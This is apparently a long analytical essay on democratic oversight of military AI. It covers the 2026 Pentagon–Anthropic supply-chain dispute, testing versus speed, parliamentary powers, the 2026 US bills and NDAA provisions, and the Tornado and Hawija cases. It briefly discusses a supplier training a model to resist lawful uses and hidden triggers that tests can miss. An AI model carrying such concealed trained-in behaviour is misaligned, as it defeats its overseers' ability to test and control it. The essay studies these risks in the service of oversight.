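In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American supplier, fought over whether a company may limit what the military does with its model. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025.

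Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for such weapons or surveillance. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government.

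The government went well beyond ending the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to give up Anthropic's products for good, barred defence contractors from all dealings with the company, even those unrelated to the military, and formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

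Hegseth used two laws for the designation, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. She found that they were probably unlawful, in a ruling reproduced on the web page *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, and the Pentagon had not considered less intrusive measures, although Congress requires it to.

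In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

The final rulings also conflicted. In July, Lin held a hearing on whether the Pentagon had designated Anthropic to punish it for constitutionally protected speech (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). On 27 August, she set aside the designation in her case and called the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Krumins and Ligon,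 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In his view, it was Hegseth's job to balance the risks of new technology.

The wording of the laws may explain part of the difference. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" could sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers what "any person" might do, so the government did not have to show there that Anthropic was an adversary.

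The appeals court majority in Washington held that the Pentagon had enough reason to see the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both suggested that this unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were enough to justify seeing a risk. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing and later dissented. Such distrust has a technical basis, because Anthropic trains Claude and could train it to resist uses that the Pentagon considers lawful. The Pentagon might not notice until an operation was under way.

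Supporters of the government make a democratic argument as well as a technical one. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because that control creates uncertainty during operations. Voters can remove a government that fights badly, but not a company's board. If officers had to ask a supplier whether an air-defence mode counted as "fully autonomous", the supplier would be making military policy.

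Sellers are normally free to decide what they sell and for which purposes, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with the supplier through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law. The supplier may also know more than the customer about where its model fails. If other companies conclude that they could lose all their defence-related business by objecting to a use, they may not warn customers about such failures.

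Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, also criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors. The case was still open in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to rehear it because the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

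The government's democratic argument is strong, since elected leaders should decide how a country fights, within the law. But its technical argument applies to any supplier of a large opaque model. Every such company influences its model through training, and a replacement for Claude would also be opaque. Removing Anthropic could solve the problem only if the Pentagon had good reason to distrust it more than other suppliers. The government could say it had such a reason, because Anthropic had openly tried to restrict lawful uses.

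A ministry can reduce this risk by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, so that the company cannot change the model later without permission. The ministry would still have to test for behaviour that the company had trained in beforehand, and tests can miss hidden triggers. But it would have the same protection against every supplier, including one that agreed to "any lawful use" and quietly delivered a poor model.

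### Is there time for stricter rules?

Those who want lighter rules say that a slow ministry can lose a war. The Department of War describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

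China is the main rival they have in mind. In 2017 it announced that it would speed up the "intelligentisation" of its armed forces, which includes AI, and its strategy involves striking weak points such as satellite links and supply lines. The United States moved slowly for decades. Goussac and Boulanin note that it conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. A detector that took 15 years to procure would be useless by the time it arrived.

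The best evidence against long testing of military AI comes from Ukraine. It was short of tanks and artillery, and Russian jamming cut the links to its drones, so it fielded drones that could complete part of an attack by themselves. Its units can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. An advantage from AI may last only months before the enemy finds a countermeasure, so a year of testing could outlast it. The government has said it does not plan to regulate AI in defence, though products in the market reportedly go through a legal and ethical review.

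Faster decisions can also save lives. A mobile rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes. Britain plans to cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes by 2027. If that lets its forces destroy a launcher before it fires again, the people its rockets would have hit survive. Those who ask for more tests should also consider the lives that faster strikes could save.

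One reply is that untested weapons can also lose wars. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead because torpedoes were expensive. The Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep, often exploded early, and often failed to explode when it hit a ship squarely. Each fault hid the next, and officials at first blamed the submarine crews. The Navy took until late 1943 to fix all the faults, and wasted many more torpedoes during the war than it had saved by not testing them.

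Suppose a new targeting system would save ten lives a month, and a proper test would take six months. Waiting would cost 60 lives. Suppose also that a serious fault would kill 300 people before anyone noticed it, and that the test would certainly find it. If $q$ is the chance that the system has such a fault, testing first saves more lives when

$$300q > 60$$

or when $q$ is above 20%. If users would notice the fault after it had killed only 30 people, testing first could never save more than 30 lives, and the army should field the system at once.

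Much therefore depends on how quickly armies discover mistakes. A drone operator usually sees on the screen that the drone has missed a tank, and can tell the manufacturer that day. But if targeting software wrongly nominates a baker as a target, the strike may look like a success, and the army may never learn who was in the truck. Ukraine's experience is good evidence for fielding drones quickly, but weaker evidence for doing the same with software that nominates people and buildings.

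Ministries can also save time without cutting tests. Testing took up only part of the 6.5 years that large British contracts used to take. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the American military, attributes slow adoption partly to uncertainty about tests and requirements. It recommends stating early what a system must be shown to do and collecting the evidence throughout the system's life. A company that knows its system must detect launchers in snow with at most one false alarm per 2,000 vehicles can start testing before it bids.

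An army could also let a new system label pictures while testers find out whether it is good enough to nominate targets. Rights to logs and stored versions would take even less time, because engineers only have to set up the storage once. This would not shorten an officer's three-minute review of a target.

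## What can parliaments find out, and what can they do?

A defence minister can tell parliament only what the ministry knows, which may not be much if the ministry has no right to see a supplier's logs or test results. The information it does have is often secret. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who worked on national security in the Biden White House, describes this combination in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. The first black box is the AI model, which nobody can fully explain, and the second is the national security establishment that uses it, which hides most of its operations from the public and many of them from Congress.

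### Secrecy and opacity together

Voters cannot judge operations they never hear about. In Deeks's account, they depend on people with security clearances to check whether the government obeys the law, acts competently and has good reasons for its decisions. These people include members of congressional committees, inspectors general, government lawyers and sometimes judges. AI makes their work harder, because someone with full access to a system may still not understand it. An inspector general could have every file on the truck beside the warehouse and still not be able to learn why the system gave it a score of 87.

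Deeks's main proposal for Congress is a law modelled on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. The AI law would define the riskiest national security uses, require senior approval for them and oblige the government to notify Congress. Deeks also wants lawyers and policy officials to take part while engineers are still designing a system. She considers agreements among close allies more realistic than a worldwide treaty.

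Covert actions are rare enough for a president to consider each one. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, so nobody could apply the same procedure to every target nomination. The law would have to cover the decision to use a system for a particular purpose, when the main evidence is test results. Congress would learn how reliable the system seemed, but nothing about a later strike on a civilian.

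Secrecy currently blocks more scrutiny than the models' opacity does. Even if engineers could explain every score that Maven produces, the explanations would be classified, and most members of Congress would be no better informed. But if the Pentagon gave Congress its error rates, its decision records and the share of nominations that reviewers reject, Congress could judge the system fairly well without any explanation of its scores. The Minab strike supports this view, because its reported causes are easy to understand and the Pentagon had still published no findings nine months later.

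A committee that cannot see the evidence has to rely on what the minister says, so opacity matters more when the military itself does not know the answer. Secrecy also removes a common remedy for opacity. When a company releases an opaque model to the public, many outsiders try it and report its mistakes, but hardly anyone outside the armed forces and their suppliers can do that with a targeting system.

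### The powers of four parliaments

The United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands give their legislatures quite different powers over the armed forces.

| | United States | Britain | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret material** | Defence and intelligence committees receive classified briefings | An intelligence committee has a legal right to secrets; the Defence Committee does not | The Defence Committee meets in private; a separate panel covers the intelligence services | Ministers must answer unless the state's interest forbids it; a closed committee of party leaders hears intelligence secrets |
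| **Deployments** | Congress declares war, but presidents often act without it | No legal say | The Bundestag must approve armed missions | The government must inform parliament in advance |
| **Procurement money** | Congress decides programme by programme | Parliament votes on large totals | The Budget Committee approves contracts above €25 million | The ministry reports on large projects before buying |
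| **Technical help** | A large audit office and a research service | An audit office and a small science office | An audit court and a technology assessment office | An audit court and a technology institute |
| **Compelling evidence** | Subpoenas, which the majority party usually controls | Committees can summon witnesses but struggle to enforce it | The Defence Committee can become an inquiry with court-like powers | A parliamentary inquiry can question witnesses under oath |

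Germany gives its parliament the strongest say over deployments. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that armed missions abroad need the Bundestag's consent. A 2005 law requires the government's request to describe the mission, the area, the number of troops, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. Members can accept or reject a request but not amend it. They could refuse approval until the government explained which AI systems its forces would use and how well those systems had done in tests.

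British members of parliament vote on military action by convention, not by right. In 2013 the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, and the government gave up the plan. In 2018 a later government joined air strikes on Syria without asking the Commons first. The Dutch government must inform parliament before it sends forces to uphold the international legal order. This helps parliament only if the information is correct, and a minister gave it wrong information after a Dutch air strike on Hawija, in Iraq.

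Congress's most effective power is its control of spending, because it decides spending in such detail. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends almost exactly the total the president requested, about $1.07 trillion, but puts about $92 billion more than he requested into areas such as munitions and drones. Congress can also withhold money until it gets evidence. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could also withhold money until the Pentagon hands over Maven's error rates.

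The power to compel evidence helps most after a strike has gone wrong. In September 2009 a German colonel called in an American air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. The bombs killed many civilians. Franz Josef Jung, defence minister at the time of the strike, left the government in November after a newspaper reported that his ministry had held back evidence of the civilian deaths. The Bundestag's Defence Committee turned itself into a committee of inquiry and questioned the colonel and the ministers. A quarter of the committee's members can demand such an inquiry, so the governing parties cannot block one. In the American Congress, by contrast, an opposition party normally has to win a majority before it can issue subpoenas.

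Few members of any parliament can judge a test report on a neural network, so parliaments need expert staff. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but its audit office, the GAO, has a science and technology team and published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. In 2022 the Dutch Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that government bodies were using and found that six failed its basic requirements. None of the nine chose military targets, but auditors with the right clearances could examine targeting software in much the same way.

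### Operations that oversight committees may not examine

A committee may have a legal right to see secret documents but no right to examine a current operation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (October 2026) compares oversight bodies in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Australia and India. It proposes that a government notify such a body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had assessed whether the harm was proportionate. The paper then examines which of the six bodies could lawfully receive this notice.

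Five of the six have some legal access to secret material and can meet in private. But a notice sent within 72 hours usually concerns an operation that is about to start or already running, and most of the laws exclude such operations. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can generally examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is no longer under way. Australian law bars its committee from examining particular operations, whether past, present or planned. The French committee cannot examine current operations or the government's instructions about them. Germany's panel oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and India's defence committee has no legal right to classified briefings. Only the American intelligence committees could receive the notice, and only for covert action, not for operations under military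 command.

The paper explains this as a political bargain in which governments gave committees access to secrets and committees promised not to second-guess operations in progress. The concern behind the bargain seems reasonable, since members who learned of a raid in advance might leak it, or might share the blame if it failed.

The bargain is less one-sided in Canadian law. A minister can stop a committee from reviewing a current operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the committee can proceed once the operation ends. The paper proposes adding a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start, so that a minister could delay the review but not withhold the record.

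The finding applies only partly to targeting software. The paper is about cyber weapons, and apart from India's defence committee, the bodies it scores mainly oversee intelligence. In Britain and Germany, the defence committees would be the natural place to examine a strike like the one on the bread truck. The German committee is not barred from examining current operations, but the British one has no legal right to secret information. The researchers also did their own scoring of the laws. When they had a language model repeat the exercise in three separate runs, in every run only the American committees qualified, but the model's scores exactly matched the researchers' in just 53% of cases.

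American law already requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, mainly those to kill or capture particular people. For offensive cyber operations, it only has to brief them once every three months. The 48-hour rule would not work for every strike in a large campaign. At the average pace of the Iran war, the committees would have received about 340 notices a day and would probably have read very few. A notice for each new AI system, or each new use of one, would be more practical.

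### The House of Lords inquiry

Britain's Parliament has examined military AI in more depth than most parliaments. In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems under Lord Lisvane, a former chief clerk of the House of Commons. In its report that December, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee found that the government had not yet lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI. It called for human control throughout the life of an autonomous weapon and for a ban on AI in nuclear command and control.

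The committee also wanted the Ministry of Defence to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon system, because the ministry did not have one. Without a definition, the ministry is hard to question. A member who asks how many autonomous weapons Britain owns cannot get a useful answer if the ministry has not decided which weapons count as autonomous.

The committee asked for Parliament to have enough information and debating time to scrutinise policy before decisions were final. It accepted that some details had to stay secret. But Parliament has ways of handling secret material, and the committee warned the government not to use secrecy to avoid accountability.

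The government replied in February 2024 and declined to adopt a definition. It said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, a claim that is difficult to test without a definition. It promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify and attack targets, and human political control of nuclear weapons at all times.

The Lords debated the report in April 2024. The House had created the committee for a single inquiry, and it no longer existed by then, so the same members could not call ministers back a year later to ask what had changed. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, which addressed some of the same concerns with compulsory steps on data and testing. A Commons inquiry into the ministry's AI expertise followed in 2025. None of this gave Parliament a right to see test results or decision records.

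### The American bills of 2026

Congress can write such rights into law, and several senators tried to in May and June 2026. Relations with the Pentagon were already poor. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* comes closest to what Deeks proposes. It covers AI for "target recommendation for lethal operations" as well as autonomous weapons, so it would apply to Maven. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would have to approve each application in writing. The Pentagon would notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first using a new category of application in operations. The notice would summarise the tests and name the people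 accountable for the application's use. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could arrive up to 48 hours after first use.

Those rules would have given Congress a summary of Maven's tests and someone to question about them. But the duty to notify applies to the first use of a category. If engineers retrained the launcher detector overnight, the committees would probably not hear about it, and their summary would describe a version no longer in service.

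Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* has the most specific rule on records. Autonomous weapons and other military AI would have to keep "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after an attack. Engineers can store the data and the operator's actions, but nobody can store the decision logic of a large neural network in a form that a person could check, so the Pentagon might offer heat maps or a language model's stated reasons instead. The requirement also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which would give a reluctant official wide discretion over what to record.

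Kelly would also have the Pentagon collect reports of incidents and near misses, including cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. Those reports would have included the strike that the analyst stopped after seeing the driver unload bread. Operators could raise concerns about a system without fear of reprisal, and the defence committees would receive a classified briefing on the reports at least twice a year.

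Such reports could help Congress estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose they show that reviewers caught 40 wrong nominations in six months, and that the same reviewers catch half of the false nominations planted in exercises. Then there were probably about 80 wrong nominations in total, and about 40 got through. This estimate would be too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. It would still be more useful to a committee than the number of caught errors alone, because a careful unit with a bad system could catch as many errors as a careless unit with a worse one.

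According to Just Security, Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but let the defence secretary waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances. One condition for a waiver is that the system makes no more errors than trained human operators. This test would not apply to software like Maven, which leaves the attack to people.

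According to Just Security, Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require weapons to be tested in realistic conditions with civilians present, and would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks. A court or committee could then summon that commander, although a commander responsible for a whole class of attacks might know little about any one of them.

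Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed propose testing systems throughout their lives and setting rules on how much human judgement each type needs. They would exempt some closely supervised weapons that the defence secretary considers safer and more reliable than the alternatives, if Congress is notified and does not object. Another bill, from Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study how AI affects soldiers' skills.

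Just Security finds that the bills give little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision. An official could comply with a general duty to keep logs by storing only the system's top-ranked label and the officer's name, which would be far too little to reconstruct the strike on the bread truck.

### The defence policy act for fiscal 2027

Bills like these rarely pass on their own, so senators try to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets American defence policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, the Senate Armed Services Committee considered its version in closed session and approved it by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June. Citizens could therefore read the resulting text but not watch their senators debate it.

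Just Security traces much of the Senate version to the senators' bills. Section 1647, which covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, would require reviews before fielding, tests in realistic conditions and a central collection of incident reports. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which means understanding the context, ensuring that the force used is lawful, and being able to stop it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces this provision to Kelly. Section 1653 calls for rules that keep a clear human chain of command over every use of force.

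Parts of this would change little, because, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out, Directive 3000.09 already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Still, a law is harder to set aside than a directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite. The definition of "ultimate human responsibility" is also weak when the software is opaque. An officer with a stop button and three minutes to use it would seem to meet much of the definition, even if they had no way to tell that the targeted truck was delivering bread.

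The Senate version adopted Slotkin's bans but dropped the waiver, which makes the ban on unsupervised lethal weapons stricter. Dropping the waiver also removes the reason for her error-rate test, which applied only to waivers.

The House passed its own version on 22 July. Section 1502 would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1524 would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, with requirements on traceability and audits. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". He argues that a human planning staff has many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how AI weighed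 the same factors.

Section 1524 would close the gap that lets targeting software on a headquarters computer avoid the tests required for software inside a missile. But the Pentagon would write the details, and the defence secretary's own strategy lists testing among the barriers to remove. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen the rules as the technology improves.

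On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) based on the House and Senate versions, and the House committee released its own copy the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not settled everything. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House bill runs to 4,110 pages and that the chambers disagreed about which other legislation to combine with it. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so this one will probably pass too, but on 8 December it was not law and did not bind the Pentagon.

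Neither the Senate committee's announcement nor Smith's first summary mentions the rules on AI targeting, so it is too early to say that sections 1647, 1653, 1502 or 1524 have survived. The House copy, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a section on the deputy directors of DOT&E and the availability of its annual reports. That could matter because Congress depends on the office for independent test results, and the office has lost half its staff.

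Some rules from the previous year's act are already in force. The Institute for Law & AI lists a framework for assessing AI models, a committee on the future of AI and a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons. The important questions about the final text for 2027 are whether it covers software that recommends targets and whether it makes the Pentagon keep records of those recommendations.

### How the public has found out

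Most of what the public knows about American military AI did not come from reports to Congress. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. A month later, Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven revealed that American forces had used Maven more than six years earlier, in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State.

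Another disclosure came from a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn statement that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to workflows in the Maven Smart System. Just Security reports that those workflows helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours of the Iran war.

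A sworn statement from a named official is better evidence than an anonymous leak, and the number of targets matches what the military had announced. But "contributed to workflows" could describe almost anything from formatting a spreadsheet to recommending a building to bomb, so the statement shows that Grok had a part in the campaign but not whether it helped choose any target. The statement is consistent with the reports that Maven used Claude, since the system can use several models.

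Political scientists call oversight that depends on disclosures like these "fire alarm" oversight, because legislators wait for somebody else to report a problem. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared it with "police patrols", in which legislators search for problems themselves, and argued that legislators prefer alarms because patrols take so much time. Alarms work reasonably well when victims can complain and reporters can reach them, but badly when a strike on a baker looks like a success, or when the survivors live in a country at war and don't know that software was involved.

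Press reports and lawsuits also mostly reveal that the military used a system, and seldom reveal how often it was wrong. But a committee can at least use them to decide what to ask for. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. After the sworn statement, an obvious request would be Grok's prompts and answers from those 96 hours and a list of the targets they concerned.

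### What each power could reveal about an unexplained system

Ordinary questions and briefings can show whether a system exists, what it does and who is in charge of it. They are less good at uncovering mistakes, because the ministry chooses what to include. A member who asks whether Maven is accurate may hear that it meets or exceeds human performance. Members learn more by asking for the number of false alarms per 1,000 vehicles in the latest test, along with the terrain and software version, because they either get figures or find out that nobody has them.

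A parliamentary committee can use compelled documents and testimony to trace a decision. It could obtain the decision record for one strike, see that the runner-up label was "crane truck", and ask the officer why they approved the nomination after three seconds. Questioning an engineer under oath could establish who decided to rely on the score of 87, though it would not explain why the system gave that score.

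Auditors are better placed to measure reliability. They could draw 300 nominations at random, find out what each target was, and compare the results with the reliability rate the military claims. Where nobody can confirm the target, they could still check whether the record is complete. If 60 of the 300 files did not record the software version, the committee would know, without understanding the model, that investigators could not replay about one in five decisions.

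Parliaments can use their control of money and their power to approve deployments before a strike happens. A budget committee that must approve a contract can insist on rights to logs and stored model versions while the supplier still wants the sale. The Bundestag could ask for test results from similar terrain before it approves a mission. These powers depend on members' willingness to say no, and few members want to refuse equipment to soldiers already under fire.

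A parliament cannobtain an explanation that engineers do not have, but it can decide which uses require one. For example, it could pay for an opaque detector that labels vehicles in video an analyst can check, and refuse to pay for an opaque system that scores people on their phone records.

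## Can coalition partners rely on systems they cannot inspect?

A parliament can refuse to pay for a system its own armed forces want, but it has no vote on an ally's software. The Bundestag cannot make the Pentagon hand over Maven's test results. A German minister might still have to answer for a strike if German aircraft carried it out on Maven's recommendation, or if Germany had supplied intelligence to the system.

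### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose a large country's software nominates the truck beside the warehouse, and a smaller coalition ally bombs the truck with its own aircraft. In law, the strike is the ally's own act, and its officers must take feasible precautions themselves, whoever nominated the target.

The ally might instead supply data, such as the radio signal in the earlier example of feature attribution. The truck in that example scored 50 without the radio match and 87 with it, so with a cut-off of 70, the ally's data would have made the truck a target. If the large country also trains its models on that data, the ally cannot easily take it back, and the data could influence strikes in a later war that the ally's parliament opposes.

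An ally that fights beside another country's automated weapons has a more immediate worry, because a mistake could kill or injure its own soldiers.

Finally, the ally might buy the same software. It then has its own contract and can negotiate for logs and test results, but it loses an independent check, since a second copy of the same model would make the same mistakes.

| How the ally depends on the system | What its parliament needs to know | What its courts need to know |
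|---|---|---|
| **It strikes a nominated target** | Error rates in similar conditions, and whether its own officers can check and refuse targets | What evidence its officers had about this target, and what they checked |
| **It supplies data** | What the other state may do with the data, and whether the resulting strikes killed civilians | What its officials knew about how the other state attacks |
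| **It fights beside the weapons** | How often the weapons mistake friendly forces for enemies | Why a weapon fired on its soldiers, according to records and witnesses |
| **It buys the same software** | How its own version performs in its own conditions | What its own decision records contain |

Most of this is evidence of reliability or traceability, and none of it requires anyone to explain a score.

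### The Tornado over Kuwait

Allies had this problem long before machine learning. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook it for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. One was the rule Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The rule was very broad because it had to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met it when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the rule should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

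Identification failed in both the aircraft and the Patriot battery. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe device, which answers coded radio queries. The Tornado's device had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the crew did not know because some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

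The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The American military also investigated and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Officials blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's faulty device. The two accounts are compatible, since a crew can follow bad rules correctly. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed failings in the Patriot system as well. If Britain had not held its own inquiry, Parliament might have heard mainly about a fault in a British aircraft.

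The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, was blunter about the American failings. It found that the main encrypted identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

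Real targets were rare, as they were for the launcher detector, so even a low error rate could make a large share of alarms false. If Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in every 10,000 sorties, it would still have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, making nearly a third of its alarms false. Patriot also shot at another coalition aircraft during the war, and the two incidents killed three people.

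The board recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, but it did not consider Patriot a failure. The system engaged every ballistic missile that threatened an area it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. An ally that demanded the system be switched off would have put other soldiers at risk.

Britain could account for the deaths fairly well because the United States cooperated. The British investigators received statements from American witnesses and said they could not have established the facts so accurately without the US Army's help. They could also find the fault in the classification rule because people had written it. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) suggests that the American military can learn from such experience as it adopts more sophisticated autonomous systems. If a neural network had classified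 the Tornado, the investigators could have replayed the radar track and tested similar ones, but they might never have found a rule to criticise.

Britain had much less power to prevent a repeat. It could order changes to its own aircraft, such as a cockpit warning for every type of failure and an identification check after each take-off. For Patriot, the inquiry could only recommend that British liaison officers follow up on the changes the Americans made.

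### The bombing of Hawija

An ally's system killed a partner's crew in the Tornado case, but depending on an ally's intelligence can also lead a partner to kill civilians. On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, the Dutch air force, acting on such intelligence, used F-16s to bomb a site in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where Islamic State was making car bombs. The explosives inside blew up, destroyed the surrounding industrial area and damaged nearby homes. At least 70 civilians died, though the planners had expected a night attack to kill none.

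The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an official commission led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, investigated the bombing. Its main conclusion was that the intelligence services had not noticed how much explosive was at the site. The American commander knew that intelligence was limited and that people lived nearby, and the commission judged that he knowingly took a risk. He considered the target important because car bombs from such factories were killing many Iraqis.

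At the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, a Dutch officer known as the Red Card Holder could veto any target that broke the law or Dutch rules. But the officer had no legal adviser and no Dutch intelligence specialist to assess the American evidence. The Americans had told their partners to bring both, and Denmark had done so.

The officer also could not see much of the evidence. The United States shared its intelligence fully only with the other members of the Five Eyes, an alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The CIA had confirmed the car-bomb factory through four human sources, but noted that the residential area next to it created a risk of collateral damage. The Dutch officers with the veto never saw this remark. The Americans redacted it from the investigation report they gave the Dutch ministry in January 2016, and the ministry first read it in a version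 journalists obtained in 2020 under American freedom-of-information law.

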